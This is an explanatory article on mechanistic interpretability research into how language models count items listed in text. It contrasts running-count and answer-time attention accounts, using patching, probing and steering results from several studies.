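# How language models count objects listed in text

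## The fruit-counting problem and the tools used on it

Language models can often state how many things a passage lists, even when the passage contains no number. Explaining how they do this is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, included it as problem 2.8, "Counting objects described in text", in a list of open problems he wrote for newcomers to the field in 2022–23. His example begins "I picked up an apple, a pear, and an orange. I was holding", and the continuation is "three fruits".

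Nanda graded his problems by difficulty from A to D and gave this one B to C, between a beginner's project of several weeks and a two- or three-month internship. He had already included the sentence in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, among some brainstormed follow-ups to a study of GPT-2 Small, a language model with roughly 100 million parameters. That study is still the best guide to what a solution would look like, but some of its terms need explaining first.

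### Inside the model

A model processes and produces text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. If each word and punctuation mark in the fruit sentence is one token, the prompt up to "holding" has sixteen tokens. At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that researchers call the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to that vector.

Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one, in proportions that sum to one. For example, a head at "holding" might put a weight of 0.3 on each of the three fruits and spread the remaining 0.1 over everything else. The MLP transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns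 the vector at "holding" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. "Holding" is therefore the answer position, where "three" must score higher than "two". A circuit is the set of components and connections between them that carries out one such task.

### The indirect-object study

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in 7 groups. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Heads at the final token use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers then copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

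The full model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. When the team replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with average values and left the MLPs intact, 87% of the gap between the two names' scores remained. The explanation was still incomplete. Disabling all the name movers at once shrank the gap by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. The team did not analyse the MLPs either, although the model could not do the task when every MLP except the first layer's was removed.

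Neglecting MLPs matters more for counting than it did for names. Nanda's rule of thumb was that attention moves information between positions while MLPs process it in place, and he thought it natural that copying the right name should depend mostly on attention heads. The counting prompt doesn't contain the answer "three" the way the name prompt contains "Mary", so some part of the model has to produce it from the list.

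Nanda also took from the study some criteria for a tractable problem. The task should be roughly algorithmic, and the answer should be a single token. The task should also have two natural answers, one right and one wrong, so that a researcher can study the difference between their scores. Its structure should be common in training text, since training then rewards the model for handling it well. The indirect-object task fits these criteria well, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it for much the same reasons.

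The fruit sentence fits less well. Counting is algorithmic, and a common number word is normally one token, but there is no obvious wrong answer like "John", so the experimenter has to choose one, such as "two". Lists of three are common in English, but lists that end by stating their total are probably much rarer. The model could also just as well follow "holding" with "them" or "the" instead of a number, though comparing only the scores for "three" and "two" avoids this last problem.

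### Reading states and changing them

Two of the standard tools only read a model's internal states. A linear probe is a simple regression trained to predict some quantity from those states. A researcher could run a model on thousands of lists, record the vector at the last item of each, and fit the probe to the number of items. If the probe predicts the number for new lists, the vector contains the count, though the model may not use it. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. Applied halfway through the layers, it would show whether "three" already scores higher than "two" at "holding".

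Activation patching intervenes, a contrast that *PatchLens* (2026) draws in its account of the method for non-experts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs. For the fruit sentence the researcher would:

1. run the model on the three-fruit prompt and store its internal states;
2. run it on a similar prompt whose right answer is "two";
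3. run the second prompt again, with one state overwritten by its stored counterpart from the first.

If the answer moves from "two" towards "three", that state carries something that separates the two cases. Writing *D* for the score of "three" minus the score of "two", the usual measure is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{two}}}{D_{\text{three}} - D_{\text{two}}}$$

which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it restores the three-fruit behaviour in full. Suppose *D* is 3 on the three-fruit prompt, −2 on the two-fruit prompt and 0.5 after the patch. The effect is then 2.5 divided by 5, or one half.

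*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the patch matters. Putting a three-fruit state into the two-fruit run tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer "three", while putting a two-fruit state into the three-fruit run tests whether the original state is necessary for that answer. The paper also warns that patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. For example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country will not reveal the components that make the answer a country. Similarly, swapping the pear for a peach could show where a model stores the identity of a fruit, but would show nothing about the total.

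### Four jobs in one sentence

A model that actually counts the fruits must recognise which words name fruits, keep the items separate (so that "dragon fruit" counts once and two separate apples count twice), total them, and choose the number word that matches the total. A model may not do these in four separate stages, but experimenters need to distinguish them because a wrong answer can come from any of them. There are two competing explanations of the totalling step. One is that the model keeps a running count as it processes the list, and the other is that it uses attention to gather the count when the answer is due.

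In English, the number comes before the noun, so after "holding" the model has to choose a number before it has written "fruits". If one of three items is a hammer, "three" is still a valid next word as long as "things" follows it.

### Getting to "three" without counting

A right answer to Nanda's sentence is weak evidence that a model is counting. The model would also output "three" if it added one to the number of commas in the list, which has two, or if it had learned from its training text that lists tend to have three items. The table compares the right answer with the answer each shortcut would give, for the original sentence and four variants.

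| Prompt | Right number of fruits | Commas plus one | Habit of threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple, a pear, and an orange | three | three | three |
| A hammer in place of the pear | two | three | three |
| A plum added as a fourth fruit | four | four | three |
| No commas: an apple and a pear and an orange | three | one | three |
| "I ate the pear" inserted before "I was holding" | two | three | three |

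Adding a fourth fruit detects a model that answers "three" out of habit, but not one that uses the comma rule. Removing the commas does the reverse. Even together, the two changes can miss other shortcuts, such as counting articles. The original list has three articles ("an", "a" and "an"), and adding the plum adds a fourth, so a careful test would remove the articles too.

The prompts with the hammer and the eaten pear detect both shortcuts in the table, but failure on them is harder to interpret. A model could count the list correctly and still not recognize that a hammer is not a fruit, or that an eaten pear is no longer being held. The hammer prompt also has to make clear that only fruits count, for instance by ending "The number of fruits I was holding was".

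The choice of objects may also affect the result. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) changed only the kind of thing to be counted, keeping the wording of the prompt and the composition of the lists constant, and found that accuracy still varied. If accuracy drops when "hammer" replaces "pear" in a list, the cause could therefore have little to do with the rule for counting. Experiments also need to control for how familiar the objects are. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) posed the same list-counting question with oranges and apples and with two rare fruits, the pitanga and the ugli. A procedure that really counts should work equally well on both versions.

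### Prompts that do not line up

Patching copies a state from a position in one run to the matching position in another. Matching positions is harder in counting tasks than it was in earlier work with names. Wang and colleagues filled fixed templates with single-token names, so swapping one name for another did not shift any later token. Zhang and Nanda likewise require replacement words to have the same number of tokens as the originals.

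Adding "a plum" and its comma after the pear lengthens the prompt from sixteen tokens to nineteen, so the two prompts no longer match position by position. Position 12 changes from "orange" to a comma, and position 16, originally the answer position, changes from "holding" to the full stop after the list. Patching position 12 of the longer prompt into position 12 of the original would replace the state of a fruit with the state of a comma, and any change in the answer would be nearly impossible to interpret.

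A researcher could instead match tokens by role, pairing "orange" with "orange" and "holding" with "holding". This causes a different problem in GPT-2 Small, which adds a position vector to each token's input. The state at "orange" in the longer prompt encodes position 15 but would be copied into position 12. Prompt length also rises with fruit count, so a component that tracks only text length could be mistaken for one that counts fruit.

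Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They divide each prompt into labelled spans and treat each span as a single position, however many tokens it contains, so "Black Plague" can fill the same slot as "war". This would allow "dragon fruit" to replace "pear". The method is less helpful when a list has an extra fruit, because it requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, and a four-item list has one more span than a three-item list. Treating the whole list as one span would make the prompts match, but would hide whatever happens from item to item.

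The simpler solution is to keep the prompt's length fixed. Automated methods still rely on this. For example, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) builds its altered prompts so that the number of tokens stays the same. In the fruit sentence, replacing "pear" with "hammer" reduces the number of fruits to two. Both words take the article "a", so the prompt still has sixteen tokens if "hammer" is a single token.

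But replacing the pear with a hammer changes an item's category as well as the total. Patching in a state that only marks the pear as a fruit could restore "three", just as patching in a state that holds the total could. Replacing the apple with an axe in some prompts and the pear with a hammer in others would help to tell these states apart. A component that carries the total should respond to either replacement, while one that only marks the pear's category should respond only when the pear is replaced. Even so, every change to the total in this design also changes some item's category.

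### Whether anyone has found the circuit

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a circuit for Nanda's sentence or a close variant. *Circuits in the wild*, a community tracker for this part of his list, numbers the problem 2.9, grades it B, and lists no existing work on it, though it lists some for factual recall. Volunteers maintain such trackers unevenly, so the blank entry is only weak evidence that no circuit has been published.

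The published results cover related problems. The closest one involving running text is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which traces how attention heads together estimate the number of characters since the last line break, partly by multiplying the number of tokens in the line by an average token length of about four. Unlike counting fruit, this task doesn't require the model to decide which words name fruits. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies heads whose output grows as a sentence approaches a requested length. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that patching models as they counted letters in words revealed no heads that specialise in carrying the letter information. For objects in images, *Counting Circuits* (2026) treats finding a complete circuit in large models as infeasible and instead identifies the important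 heads.

A circuit for the fruit sentence might not explain how models count listed objects in general. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) shows that models use different circuits for different wordings of the same task, so an explanation of "I picked up an apple" may not apply to "In the basket were an apple".

Nanda has become less enthusiastic about such projects, and by September 2025 he was advising newcomers that a circuit is worth finding only if it reveals some deeper property of the model. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which says they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering and were moving towards problems with measurable results for safety. They kept reverse engineering as "one bet among several".

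## The view that models keep a running count

On one account, a model counts items as it reads the list. The state at the first item encodes 1, the state at the second encodes 2, and so on, so at the answer position the model only has to retrieve the final count. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this view in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. Their main-text experiments use Qwen2.5 7B, a 28-layer open model from 2024, with checks on Llama 3 8B. Each list has one to nine fruit names separated by commas. A question such as "How many items are there in the following sentence?" comes before the list or, reworded, after it.

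The team first asked which part of the prompt holds the count. In prompts with the question after the list, they let the model process everything and then set the states of all the list tokens to zero. The probability of the right number fell by 0.73 on average, compared with 0.03 when they zeroed the question instead. This result alone doesn't favour a running count, because a model that counts the items only at the end would also depend on the list. But when they zeroed single items, the last one had the largest effect, reducing the probability of the right number by 0.95. If the model tallied the items only when the answer was due, the last one should matter no more than the others.

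### Reading a number out of one token

The logit lens proved too noisy for numbers, so the team built a tool called CountScope, which uses the model itself to decode a state. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a list and store its internal states at one token, such as the fourth "apple".
2. Write a short second prompt that contains a placeholder item and then asks how many of that item there are.
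3. Run the second prompt, overwriting the placeholder's states with the stored ones.
4. Record the probability that the model gives to each number as its answer.

If the second prompt contains one placeholder, the right answer is "one", so if the model answers "four", that count must have come from the transplanted state. CountScope needs no training, unlike a linear probe.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B when the question comes before the list. The item columns show the probability of decoding the item's own position. The last column shows the number the model most often decodes from the comma after that item, and its probability.

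| Position | Item in a repeated-item list | Item in a mixed list | Comma after the item, mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | "1" (0.96) |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | "3" (1.00) |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | "4" (1.00) |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.69 | "5" (0.99) |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | "6" (0.97) |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.26 | "7" (0.94) |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | "8" (0.93) |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.05 | "9" (0.90) |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.12 | no comma |

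In repeated-item lists, the items carry a nearly perfect running count. In mixed lists, which are closer to Nanda's sentence, the count is that accurate only up to the third item. From the sixth item onwards, the most likely reading is "5", whatever the item's true position.

In such regular lists, a state that encodes only position in the text could still be mistaken for a count. As with a linear probe, a successful reading also does not show that the model used that state to answer the original question. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) and *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) both report that late layers can override a correct count in the list, so it may not reach the answer.

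### The separator shortcut

In mixed lists, the commas encode the count much better than the items do. Each comma after the first encodes the number of the next item, so the last comma already encodes the total. The model's internal representations in effect follow the "commas plus one" rule from the fruit-sentence variants.

To test whether the answer depends on the commas, Hasani and colleagues overwrote the state of every comma with the state of the first. They report that the probability of the right number fell by 0.97 on average in mixed lists and by 0.75 in repeated-item lists. The effect depends heavily on length. In the appendix, the fall for mixed lists is 0.52 with three items, 0.53 with four, 0.88 with five and 1.00 with six or more. Those figures average about 0.85, so the reported 0.97 seems to describe only the longer lists. This pattern makes sense if the items are a second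 source of the count, since in mixed lists they encode it reliably only up to position 3.

Changing the commas in the text itself gives mixed results. With the question first, Qwen2.5 normally gets 92% of repeated-item lists and 100% of mixed lists right. When the team deleted some of the commas, accuracy fell to 14% and 28%. When they deleted all of them, it was 100% for repeated-item lists and 76% for mixed lists. Qwen2.5 can therefore count without commas, and a misleading number of commas lowers its accuracy more than having none. Llama 3 depends on commas far more, and without any it got only 25% of repeated-item lists and 6% of mixed lists right.

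### Continuing a count from another list

The most direct test of a running count is to transplant one into another list and see whether the model carries on from it. The team took the states of the last *k* items of a source list and wrote them over the first *k* items of a target list. If each item's count depends only on the count just before it, the model should continue from the source's total and answer

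$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k$$

Suppose the source has five apples, the target has four and *k* is 2. The first two target items now carry the source's counts of 4 and 5. If the model keeps a running count, the two remaining items should raise it to 6 and then 7, which matches the formula: 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. A model that recounted the visible items would still answer "four".

The team scored the result with a measure of causal influence. Writing *p* for the probability of the predicted answer and *q* for that of the original answer, it is

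$$\text{CI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}) + (q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}})\right]$$

The score is 1 if the patch moves all the probability from the original answer to the predicted one, and 0 if it changes nothing.

| Position of the question | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the list | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| After the list | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

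When the question came first and two items were transplanted, the model nearly always continued the source's count. Transplanting one item scored 0.23, but all of that came from the original answer becoming less likely. The predicted number received a probability of 0.00, so the transplant disrupted the count without carrying over a new one.

The bottom row gives the weakest support for a running count. A language model processes text from left to right, so when the question comes last, it has processed the whole list before it reaches the instruction to count. Part of the drop may come from a lower starting point. In a condition where the patch had no effect, the right number had a probability of about 0.40 with the question last, compared with 1.00 with the question first, which left the score less room to rise. But the probability of the predicted number itself reached only 0.10 for two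 items and 0.23 for three. These results support a running count mainly when the question comes before the list.

Hasani and colleagues call the counter memoryless, meaning it updates from the latest count alone. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, did a similar test with larger open models and longer sequences of identical items. They replaced the states of the last eight to twelve items with states from a list of a different length, added new items and asked the model for the total. The answer equalled the transplanted count plus the number of new items in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Writing a model's own states back in did not change its answers.

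This is good independent evidence that models can carry a count along a list. But "memoryless" doesn't fit gpt-oss-20b neatly, because windows of one, two or four items carried none of the count. The count in that model seems to depend on a stretch of recent items rather than a single latest value. The difference from Qwen2.5 may come from the longer lists or from the models themselves.

### Separate counts and the largest-count rule

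When a list groups its items by type, as in "apple, apple, orange, orange, orange, peach, peach, peach, peach", CountScope finds a separate count for each type, reaching 2 at the last apple, 3 at the last orange and 4 at the last peach. If four more apples follow the oranges, the apple count starts again and ends at 4 instead of 6. If a single different item interrupts the apples, the count continues. These resets are the best evidence that the model's state encodes more than position in the list, because position would not fall back to 1 when a new fruit begins.

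In "apple, pear, orange", every type occurs once, so separate counts for each type would all be 1, yet CountScope reads 1, 2 and 3. Perhaps a count resets only after a run of repeats ends, so a list with no repeats never triggers a reset, but the experiments do not settle this.

Llama 3's answers suggest that separate counts can interfere with a total. When the question came before a list that repeated some fruits but not others, the model counted one type of fruit correctly 90% of the time, but got the total right only 1% of the time. Qwen2.5 was right 88% and 71% of the time, respectively.

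A running count also needs a way out of the list, and the obvious one is to copy the number at the last item. To test this, the team gave the last item of one list the state of the last item from another. When the source list was longer, the answer tended to follow the source. When it was shorter, the answer tended to be the target's total minus one. For example, if the last item of a six-item list receives a state from a four-item list, the fifth item still encodes 5, and the model should answer "five". For *k* transplanted items the rule is

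$$\max(N_{\text{source}},\ N_{\text{target}} - k)$$

so the model seems to search the list for the largest count instead of copying the final one. The support is again uneven. With the question first, the scores for one or two items range from 0.25 to 0.80, and with the question last they range from 0.05 to 0.32. The rule also blurs the line between the two accounts, because finding the largest count means comparing states across the whole list when the answer is due.

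### Shifting a count by adding a vector

If items encode their counts in a consistent way, adding the right vector to a state should change its count. Hasani and colleagues averaged the states at each list position over different fruits and subtracted one average from another. To make the third apple behave like a sixth, they changed its state *h* to

$$h' = h + (\mu_6 - \mu_3)$$

where μ₃ and μ₆ are the averages at positions 3 and 6. They did this in layers 21 to 26 and let the model finish its computation. The causal influence scores were 0.69, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.60 for shifts of one to four places. Vectors from fruit lists also worked on lists of animals, where the model gave the intended number 68% of the time on average. What the model stores about the count is therefore at least partly separate from what it stores about apples.

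Steering the count works less reliably in other models and layouts. Dai and Fan shifted the count at every item position in six open models. The answer moved with it by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift in three of them, and barely moved in the other three. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that steering also failed to move the answer reliably when the items were records scattered through a long text.

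### The fruit sentence

If the results from mixed lists carried over to "I picked up an apple, a pear, and an orange. I was holding", the states along the list would encode these numbers:

| Token | Predicted count |
|---|---|
| apple | 1 |
| first comma | 1 |
| pear | 2 |
| second comma | 3 |
| orange | 3 |

The model would encode 3 at the second comma, before processing "orange". At "holding", attention heads would attend to the list, select the largest count, 3, and raise the score of "three".

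There are good reasons to doubt this prediction. The numbers for commas come from lists that follow a counting question, while Nanda's sentence contains no request for a count before the answer is due. In that respect it resembles the prompts with the question last, where the evidence is weakest. The sentence also contains articles, which the experimental lists don't, and has "and" after its second comma, where those lists would have the next item.

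A simple test is to leave out the second comma, as many writers would. In "an apple, a pear and an orange", the only comma should encode 1, so "three" would have to come from "orange" or perhaps "and". A model that relies mostly on commas should do worse on this version, but one that also uses the items might still count correctly, since the third item in a mixed list encodes its position almost perfectly.

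The eaten pear is a harder case because the largest count in the list is still 3, so the model would need a further step to subtract the pear.

The team also tried text that looks more like prose. They used templates such as "Short report: Keyword: apple. Repeat: apple. Confirm: apple." and decoded the right count with an average probability of 0.81. So commas aren't essential, but the templates still repeat one word at regular intervals. They don't cover sentences that list different objects among verbs and articles.

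### Depth and long lists

A running count should work easily for three items but might fail on long lists. Attention in one layer can use only what earlier layers have written at previous positions. If the model gets the count at item 4 by adding one to the count at item 3, it must have worked out the count at item 3 in an earlier layer. Each item in a strictly step-by-step count therefore needs a later layer than the one before, and a long enough list would need more layers than the model has.

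Hasani and colleagues looked for this limit by transplanting an item's states only up to a chosen layer and letting the model compute the rest. In Qwen2.5 7B, the counts from 1 to 9 became readable in order between roughly layers 5 and 16, or about 1.4 layers for each extra item. At that pace, the model would use all 28 of its layers by around 17 items.

The same group started from this limit in a second study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026). They used vertical bars to split long lists of repeated items into parts. The lists had 11 to 50 items in parts of six to nine for open models, and 51 to 100 items in parts of 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team compared whole lists with split ones, and prompts that asked only for the total with prompts that asked for steps. For a split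 list, the steps were to write down the count of each part and then add the counts.

| Model and list length | Whole, total only | Whole, with steps | Split, total only | Split, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 11–20 | 38% | 45% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B, 11–20 | 80% | 29% | 8% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
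| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For most of these models, splitting the list helped only when the model also wrote down the partial counts. Splitting without writing them down often lowered accuracy, which fits the resets and the largest-count rule. If the count restarts at each bar and the model outputs the largest count, its answer will be the size of the biggest part. On lists of 11 to 30 items split this way, 43.6% of Llama 3's errors matched that size, but only 13% of Qwen2.5's did, so the rule explains few of Qwen2.5's errors.

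The gains fit a limit on how far a model can count in one go, but they don't show that depth sets that limit. Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a version of the same model with extra mathematical training, got 95% of whole lists of 11 to 20 items right without writing any steps, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. Both have 28 layers, so depth can't explain the difference. When answering at once, all six of Dai and Fan's models counted at least 28 identical items correctly more often than not. One of them has only 24 layers, so some models must be able to advance the count by more than one item per layer. Deeper layers may help with larger counts, but training also matters.

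The 2026 study traced the partial counts from the list to the final sum inside Qwen2.5 7B. Using CountScope, the study found each part's count at its last item and, more reliably, at its last comma. The count restarted after each bar. Zeroing that item and comma sharply reduced the model's probability of writing the right partial count. When the model wrote a partial count, attention from that position went mainly to the same two tokens, most strongly in layers 19 to 23. Blocking heads one at a time showed that head 13 in layer 22 mattered most for this transfer.

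A different head in the same layer, head 1, mattered most when the model produced the final total. At that point, attention went to the partial counts the model had written and hardly at all to the original list. To check that the total depended on those written steps, the team swapped some of the model's internal states between two answers, one with partial counts of 7, 4 and 8 and the other with 5, 6 and 3. Swapping the states for the second part in layers 18 to 24 changed the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12, as if the 4 and the 6 had been swapped.

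Most of the remaining errors came from the partial counts. Qwen2.5 got every partial count right in only 53% of cases, even though no part had more than nine items. Its final addition was correct 86% of the time.

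## The view that models gather the count at the answer

On this view, the model can process the items without counting them, and an attention head at the answer position then attends to all of them at once. But attention takes a weighted average, and an average does not grow with the number of things in it. If a head attended only to the fruits, and each fruit contributed the same "fruit" vector, the head's output would be the same for three fruits as for thirty.

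A start token gets round this. Many models put a special token at the beginning of every prompt, and heads can attend to it as well. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over the start token and *n* items. The start token's weight is then

$$w = \frac{1}{n+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{1}{w} - 1$$

With three items the weight is 0.25, and with four it is 0.20. If the start token's vector points in a direction that no item shares, this weight determines how far the head's output extends in that direction, and an MLP can convert that distance into a count.

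The method works best for small counts. The weight is 0.048 for twenty items and 0.045 for twenty-one, a gap of only about 0.002. An error of 0.002 in the weight would turn a count of 3 into 3.03, which still rounds to the right answer, but it would turn 20 into 20.9. The method's advantage is that the head counts the whole list in one layer, however long the list is, whereas a strict step-by-step count needs more layers for each item.

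### Small models that count this way

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models on lists of ten tokens drawn from an alphabet of 32. For each token, the model had to output how many times that token occurred in the list. For example, the right output for A, B, D, D, B, B would be 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3.

Their best model with a start token and only two hidden units in its MLP reached 99.9% accuracy. The weight on the start token varied with how often the token in question occurred. To check that the MLP used this weight, the team fed it artificial mixtures of vectors and varied only the start token's share. The predicted count changed accordingly. Unlike the head in the even-spread example, the learned head gave matching tokens less weight than non-matching ones, so in a list of fixed length the start token's weight should rise with the count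 instead of falling.

Behrens and colleagues call this relation-based counting, because attention compares the tokens. When they removed the start token and kept the rule that attention weights sum to one, models needed inventory-based counting, which takes a larger MLP. The MLP has at least one hidden unit for every token in the alphabet and uses these units to measure the share of the list that each token makes up. Every list has ten tokens, so a share of 30% always means a count of three.

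These models had no information about position, and their tokens could also attend to later tokens, which language models do not allow. They also counted copies of one token, whereas the fruits in Nanda's sentence are all different, so a head there would have to match them by category. Not every small model learns the method. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* reports that a standard one-layer model in its 2023 experiments could not learn to count in parallel.

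Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, worked out how large a model has to be to count. In one of their constructions, a token attends only to copies of itself, so each of *c* copies gets a weight of 1/*c*, and the MLP inverts that fraction to get the count. They prove that the MLP's width must grow in proportion to the length of the text. Another construction avoids the inversion by giving every token in the vocabulary its own direction, but the model's vectors then need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and language models' vectors have far fewer.

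The width limit is unlikely to matter for three fruits, since even GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units in each MLP. Yehudai and colleagues tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Errors grew with list length in all four, but much more slowly in Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 than in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The team attributes this difference to Qwen and Phi's training on code, mathematics and synthetic logic problems. If training makes that much difference, the architecture's limits probably don't explain most of the errors at these lengths.

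### Records scattered through a long text

The best evidence for this account in full-sized models comes from Shan and colleagues, who hid short records in passages made from Paul Graham's essays. A typical record reads "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." Before each passage, they instructed the model to count such records, and after it they asked for the total. They tested twelve groups of models, using thirty passages for each combination of record count and passage length. For direct answers in 1,000-token passages, median accuracy was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty.

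To see how the models reached these answers, the team examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens. They looked for attention heads that attended to many records at once from the answer position, and ranked them by a broad retrieval score:

$$B = \frac{M \times E}{N}$$

*M* is the share of the head's attention that falls on records, *N* is the number of records, and *E* is the effective number of records the head attends to, calculated from how evenly it divides its attention among them. A head that splits 0.6 of its attention equally among four records has an *E* of 4 and scores 0.6. If all of that attention went to one record, *E* would be 1 and the score would be 0.15.

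Removing the contribution of the 32 highest-scoring heads at the answer position changed Qwen's answers by an average of 54.5% of the true count. For Gemma, removing six heads changed them by 24.7%. Removing random heads from the same layers changed the answers by only 4.0% and 6.0%. These prompts had one to five records, so the heads matter even for counts as small as Nanda's.

The largest-count rule would also require broad attention, but the states at the records fit a running count poorly. A linear probe could predict a record's place in the sequence fairly well (*R*² of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.83 for Gemma). Yet when the team assigned each state to the nearest average state for places 1 to 10, only 46% of the assignments were correct for Qwen and 40% for Gemma. The states roughly track progress through the passage, and some of that may only reflect position in the text.

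Two interventions also support this view. In the first, the team replaced the records with ordinary text and then restored their original states. Restoring whole records at the first layer reduced the error by about half the true count. Restoring only the last token of each record, where a running count would be expected, changed the error by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The second intervention tried to steer the count at the last record, using ten three-record prompts per model that it had answered correctly. Gemma's answers never changed. Pushing the count upwards changed Qwen's answer seven times across all the layers tested, but six of those changes were from 3 down to 2. This is weak evidence against a running count, because the test used so few prompts and only one strength of push. But the result is what one would expect if the answer drew on all the records rather than mainly on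 the last.

The blurring of large counts also fits this view. At the answer position, the average states for neighbouring counts were much closer together at the top of the range (8, 9 and 10) than at the bottom (1, 2 and 3). The ratio of the top separation to the bottom one was 0.057 for Qwen and 0.106 for Gemma, and the even-spread head would give 0.077. The agreement may be partly luck, because these states come from late layers, after many MLPs have acted on them, and the separation did not shrink smoothly from one count to the next.

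### One record at a time

In thinking mode, the same models usually list the records before giving a total. Their attention also changes, with certain heads attending mainly to the next record in the passage just before the model writes each item. In one Qwen example, about 90% of the attention to records went to the next one. Removing these heads increased the rate at which the model missed the next item by 60 percentage points for Qwen and 80 for Gemma. Removing random heads increased it by 10 points for Qwen and 6.7 for Gemma.

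Shan and colleagues then tested whether a model's internal states track its progress as it lists items. They used lists without numbers, so that the model could not continue a visible sequence, and replaced the states at one item with those from the next. Suppose the model has just listed the third record and receives the states from the fourth. If those states mark its progress, it should skip the fourth record and list the fifth. Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with none for Qwen and two for Gemma when the team put an item's own states back. After a successful skip, the models nearly always listed the correct record next.

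This resembles the continued counts of the previous section, but the transplanted states also carry the content of the record. A model given the state for "Seoul" might find Seoul in the passage and move on to the next record without using any number. The transplants can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The final total comes from the list the model writes. When the team zeroed the original records after the model had finished its list, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Zeroing the list instead reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%. Thinking mode therefore turns a count of scattered items into a count of adjacent items that the model has written. The model can't do this with Nanda's sentence, because the number has to come next.

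### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes a count that seems to fit both accounts. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, makes this count when it continues text that wraps at a fixed width. To predict a line break, the model needs a count of the characters already in the current line.

Anthropic's researchers found this count at every token. For lines of up to 150 characters, a linear probe could predict it after the model's first two layers with an *R*² of 0.985. The model also uses the count. In one test sentence, replacing the part of the state that encodes the current count with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

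A probe that found such a count at every token would seem to confirm a running count. But the model doesn't obtain it by adding each token's length to the total at the token before. The heads that build it look back to the last line break, which plays the part of the start token. In a simplified version with one head, each new token takes a fixed share α of the attention, so after *j* tokens the line break keeps

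$$1 - \alpha j$$

This falls by the same amount for every token, so successive counts stay equally easy to tell apart, unlike with 1/(*n*+1), but it reaches zero after 1/α tokens. The real model divides the range among several heads. One of them attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. While it attends to the line break, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. Afterwards it favours about 40, with a correction for long or short tokens. Five such heads in the first layer predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

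The researchers could also interfere with these heads by inserting the string "@@" into ordinary prose. The heads then attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model became less likely to break the line correctly. In some records of code changes, "@@" marks the start of a section, where a count might reasonably begin again. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive pairs were largely symbols used in code.

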